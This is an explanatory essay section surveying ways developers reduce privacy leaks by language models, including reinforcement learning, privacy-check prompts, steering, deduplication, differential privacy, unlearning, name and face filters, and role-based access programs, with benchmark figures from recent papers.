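Models can be trained to leak less information. In *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, Lan, Inan and Abdelnabi (2025) used about 700 invented examples to train models to consider which information a task needs before answering. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Answers scored well if they completed the task with suitable information and badly if they revealed anything else.

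Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI* gives the results on PrivacyLens. The table lists the share of cases with a leak, followed in brackets by a helpfulness score out of 3.

| Model | Original | Told to reason first | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 47.9% (1.78) | 28.8% (1.17) | 31.1% (1.84) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 50.3% (1.99) | 44.8% (2.13) | 33.7% (2.08) |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 52.9% (2.37) | 42.8% (2.27) | 33.9% (2.30) |
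| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.2% (1.05) | 21.3% (1.29) | 18.5% (1.18) |

Training reduced leaks by about a third in three of the four models without making them much less helpful. Mistral leaked slightly less when it was only told to reason first, but it also became much less helpful. Llama did not improve. It was by far the least helpful model to begin with, so it may have leaked little mainly because it did little of what users asked.

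A developer can also add a check without retraining the model. Microsoft's PrivacyChecker is a set of instructions that has a model list each flow of information in a planned message and decide whether to allow it. It reduced GPT-4o's leaks on PrivacyLens from 33% to 8%. In tests with OpenAI's o3 on agents that used real email and note-taking tools, it reduced leaks from 24.3% to 6.7% in tasks with two tools, but only from 28.6% to 16.7% in tasks with three.

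Keeping leaks low over many tasks is harder. *It Takes Two* (2026) tested a small Qwen model on CIMemories and found a violation rate of about 26% after 48 tasks. The reinforcement learning method from Lan and colleagues lowered the rate only to about 21%, while the paper's own method, SELFCI, kept it below 5%. A model can also achieve a low violation rate by sharing too little, so before relying on this result, a developer would have to check that the model still shares the information the tasks need.

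### How ordinary fine-tuning can undo the training

Companies often fine-tune a model for a particular job, such as customer support. *Privacy Collapse* (Goel, Emde and colleagues, 2026) found that this can badly damage the model's judgment about privacy, even if the fine-tuning data contains no privacy violations.

In their main experiment, they created 3,000 requests to an office assistant and wrote two equally useful answers to each. In one set, the assistant asked permission before using information from the user's emails or files, while in the other it used whatever it judged relevant without asking. They fine-tuned copies of the same models on each set, then tested them on PrivacyLens, where the models had to choose between a response that protected private information and one that revealed it.

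Models that had learned to use information without asking lost an average of 70% of their original accuracy, and GPT-4o-mini lost 98%. The paper also reports a fall from about 90% accuracy to between 6% and 12%, a loss of roughly 87% to 93%, so its figures don't match exactly. Models that had learned to ask first lost less than 1.5%, which shows that fine-tuning itself was not the cause. On CIMemories, the average loss was 15%.

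Ordinary datasets had smaller effects. Conversations about emotional experiences reduced accuracy on PrivacyLens by 20% to 24%, and customer support conversations by 17% to 19%. Code that printed a program's internal variables reduced accuracy by about as much, although the code had nothing to do with people. Grade-school math problems made almost no difference. The researchers suggest that the harmful datasets trained models to treat any information they had access to as free to use.

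A developer could easily miss the damage by testing only general knowledge and AgentHarm, which measures whether agents carry out harmful requests. After fine-tuning on the emotional or customer support conversations, the models' AgentHarm scores changed by at most 2%, and their general knowledge scores stayed the same or improved.

The researchers found partial remedies. Removing the 10% of emotional conversations that seemed most harmful to privacy reduced GPT-4o-mini's loss from 24% to 15%. Mixing equal amounts of the two kinds of office data reduced its loss from 98% to 65%, which would still be unacceptable in most uses. It is safer to rerun a privacy benchmark after every round of fine-tuning and not release the model if its score has dropped.

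### Norms inside models that still leak

A model might leak private information because it can't distinguish appropriate from inappropriate sharing, or because it makes the distinction internally but doesn't act on it. In *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?*, Wang, Xiong and Shu (2026) investigated this with probes, which are simple classifiers that read the numbers inside a model while it processes a text. If a probe can predict from these numbers whether sharing the information is appropriate, the model's internal state contains information about the privacy norm.

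The researchers trained probes on 500 pairs of invented situations. In one pair, a doctor discusses a patient's depression either with a specialist or with friends at a dinner party. The probes separated the two kinds of situation perfectly in all four models. That result alone is weak evidence, since a probe could succeed by detecting words like "party". The probes' performance on ConfAIde's differently worded descriptions, with an AUC of up to 0.84, is more convincing.

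Yet the models often revealed secrets. Llama 3.1 8B did so in 42.5% of 200 role-play scenarios. Sharing was inappropriate in half of the scenarios, so if all the leaks occurred there, the model revealed 85 of the 100 secrets it should have kept. This fits the gap Shao and colleagues found between models' answers and their actions. However, a probe can detect information that a model never uses, so the result doesn't prove that the model had reached the right decision and then failed to act on it.

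The researchers also tried steering, which changes a model's behavior by adding numbers to its internal state. They found separate directions for the recipient, the type of information and the transmission principle, and steered the model along all three. In the role-play scenarios, Llama's leak rate fell from 42.5% to 5% according to the paper's table, or to 0.5% according to its text. On ConfAIde's stories about confided secrets, it fell from 24.1% to 2.6% with mild steering.

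Steering can also increase leaks. Pushing along only one of the three directions raised Llama 3.1's leak rate on those stories to between 53% and 63%. Stronger steering along all three raised the older Llama 2's leak rate from 23.7% to 43.3%, and it can make a model's answers worse in general. A developer would therefore have to test steering on each model, and it isn't yet a dependable way to enforce a norm.

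### Removing and de-duplicating data

A developer's first chance to intervene is before training. If the developer deletes Lind's staff page and every copy of it from the training data, the model can't memorize her phone number from them. Automatic filters can also find most phone numbers and email addresses by their format and replace them with invented ones.

Deleting personal data from the training set misses whatever the developer fails to recognize. A filter that searches for "Marta Lind" will not find her forum posts under a nickname, and automatic face blurring misses many faces. A model may still infer a deleted fact, such as her email address. Deletion also does not help if someone later supplies her photograph with a request. It can remove useful information too. Students need the registry's phone number, and a model trained without politicians' names would struggle to explain an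 election. To remove the data's influence from an existing model, the developer would have to retrain it.

De-duplication keeps one copy of each repeated text or image and removes the rest. It is relatively inexpensive and often makes training more efficient. According to *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021), models trained on de-duplicated text produced memorized passages about ten times less often. If forty websites had copied Lind's staff page, de-duplication would greatly reduce the risk of a model reciting it.

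Removing duplicates from the training data does much less to stop a model from learning facts about a person or how to draw their face. Differently worded articles and different photographs are not duplicates, so they all stay in.

### Training with differential privacy

Differential privacy is a guarantee that adding or removing one record changes the probability of any training outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, apart from a tiny allowance δ. The smaller ε is, the harder it is to tell from the model whether the record was in its training data.

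To provide this guarantee, a developer limits how much each record can change the weights and adds random noise during training. The guarantee also limits membership inference:

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

When a model is trained with differential privacy at an ε of 2 and a negligible δ, a test that wrongly flags 1% of records from outside the training data can correctly flag at most 7.4% of those inside it. This limit holds for every possible test, including those not yet invented, and no other control on training provides such a general guarantee.

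The guarantee covers each record separately, not a person's records as a whole. If Lind's phone number appears in ten records, the ε for all ten together is 20 and the factor is about 485 million, which is no protection. A model can therefore still learn what many documents repeat. In effect, differential privacy treats widespread information as public and information from a single source as private. It would tend to hide Lind's harmless office number if only her staff page listed it, but not a rumor about her that hundreds of people had copied.

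The main drawback is lower quality. In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter model trained from the start with an ε of at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Google detected no memorization when it prompted the model with the beginnings of training passages, but it said the model was roughly as useful as ordinary models from about five years earlier. Few developers of commercial chatbots would accept that for their main model. The loss of quality may be easier to justify when a hospital fine-tunes a model on patient records.

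Mireshghallah, Kim and colleagues point out that differential privacy doesn't account for context. It doesn't stop an assistant from repeating a secret it has just read in a prompt or on a web page.

### Unlearning a person afterwards

A developer can try to remove what a trained model has learned about a person. The only sure method is to train the model again without that person's data, which takes about as much computation as the first time. Unlearning methods are meant to approximate that result with less computation. They typically train the model to give the unwanted text a lower probability while preserving its answers on other subjects.

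A model may seem to have forgotten something that can still be recovered. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025) tested several methods for removing knowledge of news articles and books from models, then quantized the models. Quantization stores each weight with fewer digits to save memory. With methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities, the models retained an average of 21% of the unwanted knowledge before 4-bit quantization and 83% after. These methods change the weights so little that rounding can undo the change.

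The experiment did not involve facts about individuals, so the percentages may be different for someone like Lind. But it shows why a developer can't confirm that facts about her have been removed from a model by asking it a few questions. The developer would have to test the model again with different prompts, and after quantization or further fine-tuning. A more forceful method might remove the facts more reliably, but it might also remove facts about her colleagues or the university. The developer also can't change copies of an open model that users have already downloaded.

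Unlearning also can't help when a model invents a crime for an unfamiliar name, as may have happened to Arve Hjalmar Holmen, because there is no memorized information to remove.

### Filtering names and faces

The last opportunity to intervene is when the model produces its answer. A separate program can search the text for a name or phone number and stop the answer before the user sees it. This takes little computation, has an immediate effect and works whether the model learned the information in training, found it in a web search or made it up.

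In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT could not write the name "David Mayer". Whatever the user had asked, it broke off its answer and displayed an error message. The same thing happened with several other names, including Jonathan Turley, a law professor, and Brian Hood, an Australian mayor. ChatGPT had previously made false accusations against both men, so OpenAI may have blocked their names to keep that from happening again. OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake, and soon lifted that block.

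A filter like this can't distinguish one David Mayer from another, or a false accusation from a harmless mention. A teacher with a pupil of that name could not have used ChatGPT to write a class list. The block also let strangers interfere with other people's requests. Riley Goodside, who tests language models, showed that ChatGPT stopped partway through its answer if an image contained the name in barely legible text.

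The filter would also miss a description that leaves out the name, such as "the woman in charge of exam records at Northfield University". Ganesh and colleagues describe the same weakness in tools that remove listed words from users' prompts. These tools often fail when sensitive information takes an unexpected form, and an attacker may be able to use the remaining clues to reconstruct what they removed.

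Filtering faces is harder still, because the service needs reference photographs of everyone it wants to protect. To keep Lind out of generated pictures, it would have to store a biometric description of her face. A long list also leads to many false matches. Suppose the service compares each picture with 10,000 protected people and wrongly matches an unrelated face once in 100,000 comparisons. It would then block almost 10% of pictures that show none of those people. A stricter cut-off would reduce these errors but miss more real likenesses. Anyone who runs an open model on their own computer can also leave out the filter.

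### Which standard is easier to enforce

The public/private test seems easier to enforce. A developer could give an assistant a list of permitted sources, such as official staff directories, and block databases known to contain leaked information. An auditor could check the list and get the same result every time, but the list contains no information about who is asking.

This advantage largely disappears when a model answers from its weights, because there is usually no source to check against the list. The developer can still block particular names or types of information, but those blocks don't test whether the information is public.

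Rules based on contextual integrity can be just as consistent if someone has already decided who may see what. *Privacy Conductor* (Thornton, Pritom and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that controls which documents a clinic's assistant receives. It checks whether the user's role permits access and, for a patient's record, whether the user is assigned to that patient. The program withholds documents that fail these checks, so the assistant can't reveal them. In a test with 105 invented documents and 24 users, the program followed its policy in all 2,520 combinations, as a correctly written program should.

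The results were much worse when language models decided who should have access to each document. Across seven configurations of six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, they chose the right sensitivity category for 78% to 86% of the documents but the exact list of permitted roles for only 23% to 80%. Some of the mismatches may be reasonable disagreements, since the answer key was a single policy. But that can't explain why the models also contradicted themselves. When the researchers repeated the same request five times, between 13 and 124 of the 2,520 access decisions changed.

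The researchers also gave the models 214 flows of information from court cases involving HIPAA, the US health privacy law. The most accurate model, GPT-5.4-mini, matched the legal classification in 87.8% of them but permitted 11 of the 20 flows that the law prohibits. High overall accuracy can therefore hide frequent mistakes on prohibited flows, the cases that matter most.

Inconsistent decisions are also hard to audit. Suppose a chatbot wrongly gives out Lind's office hours in one of every 100 conversations with someone who has threatened her. An auditor who tried 100 such conversations would have a 37% chance of seeing no mistakes. Even if the auditor found a mistake, the developer might be unable to reproduce it.

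A hospital or university can avoid much of this by having a fixed program enforce staff-written rules about roles. A public chatbot doesn't know its users' roles, so its developer has to rely more on the model's judgment. The developer can limit the damage by letting the model refuse more than the fixed rules require, but never release what they forbid. The model could then withhold Lind's office hours from the man she has blocked, and a persuasive story could not get it to reveal a stranger's home address. But someone would have to write exceptions for cases such as the mayor who prints her cell phone number on campaign leaflets.
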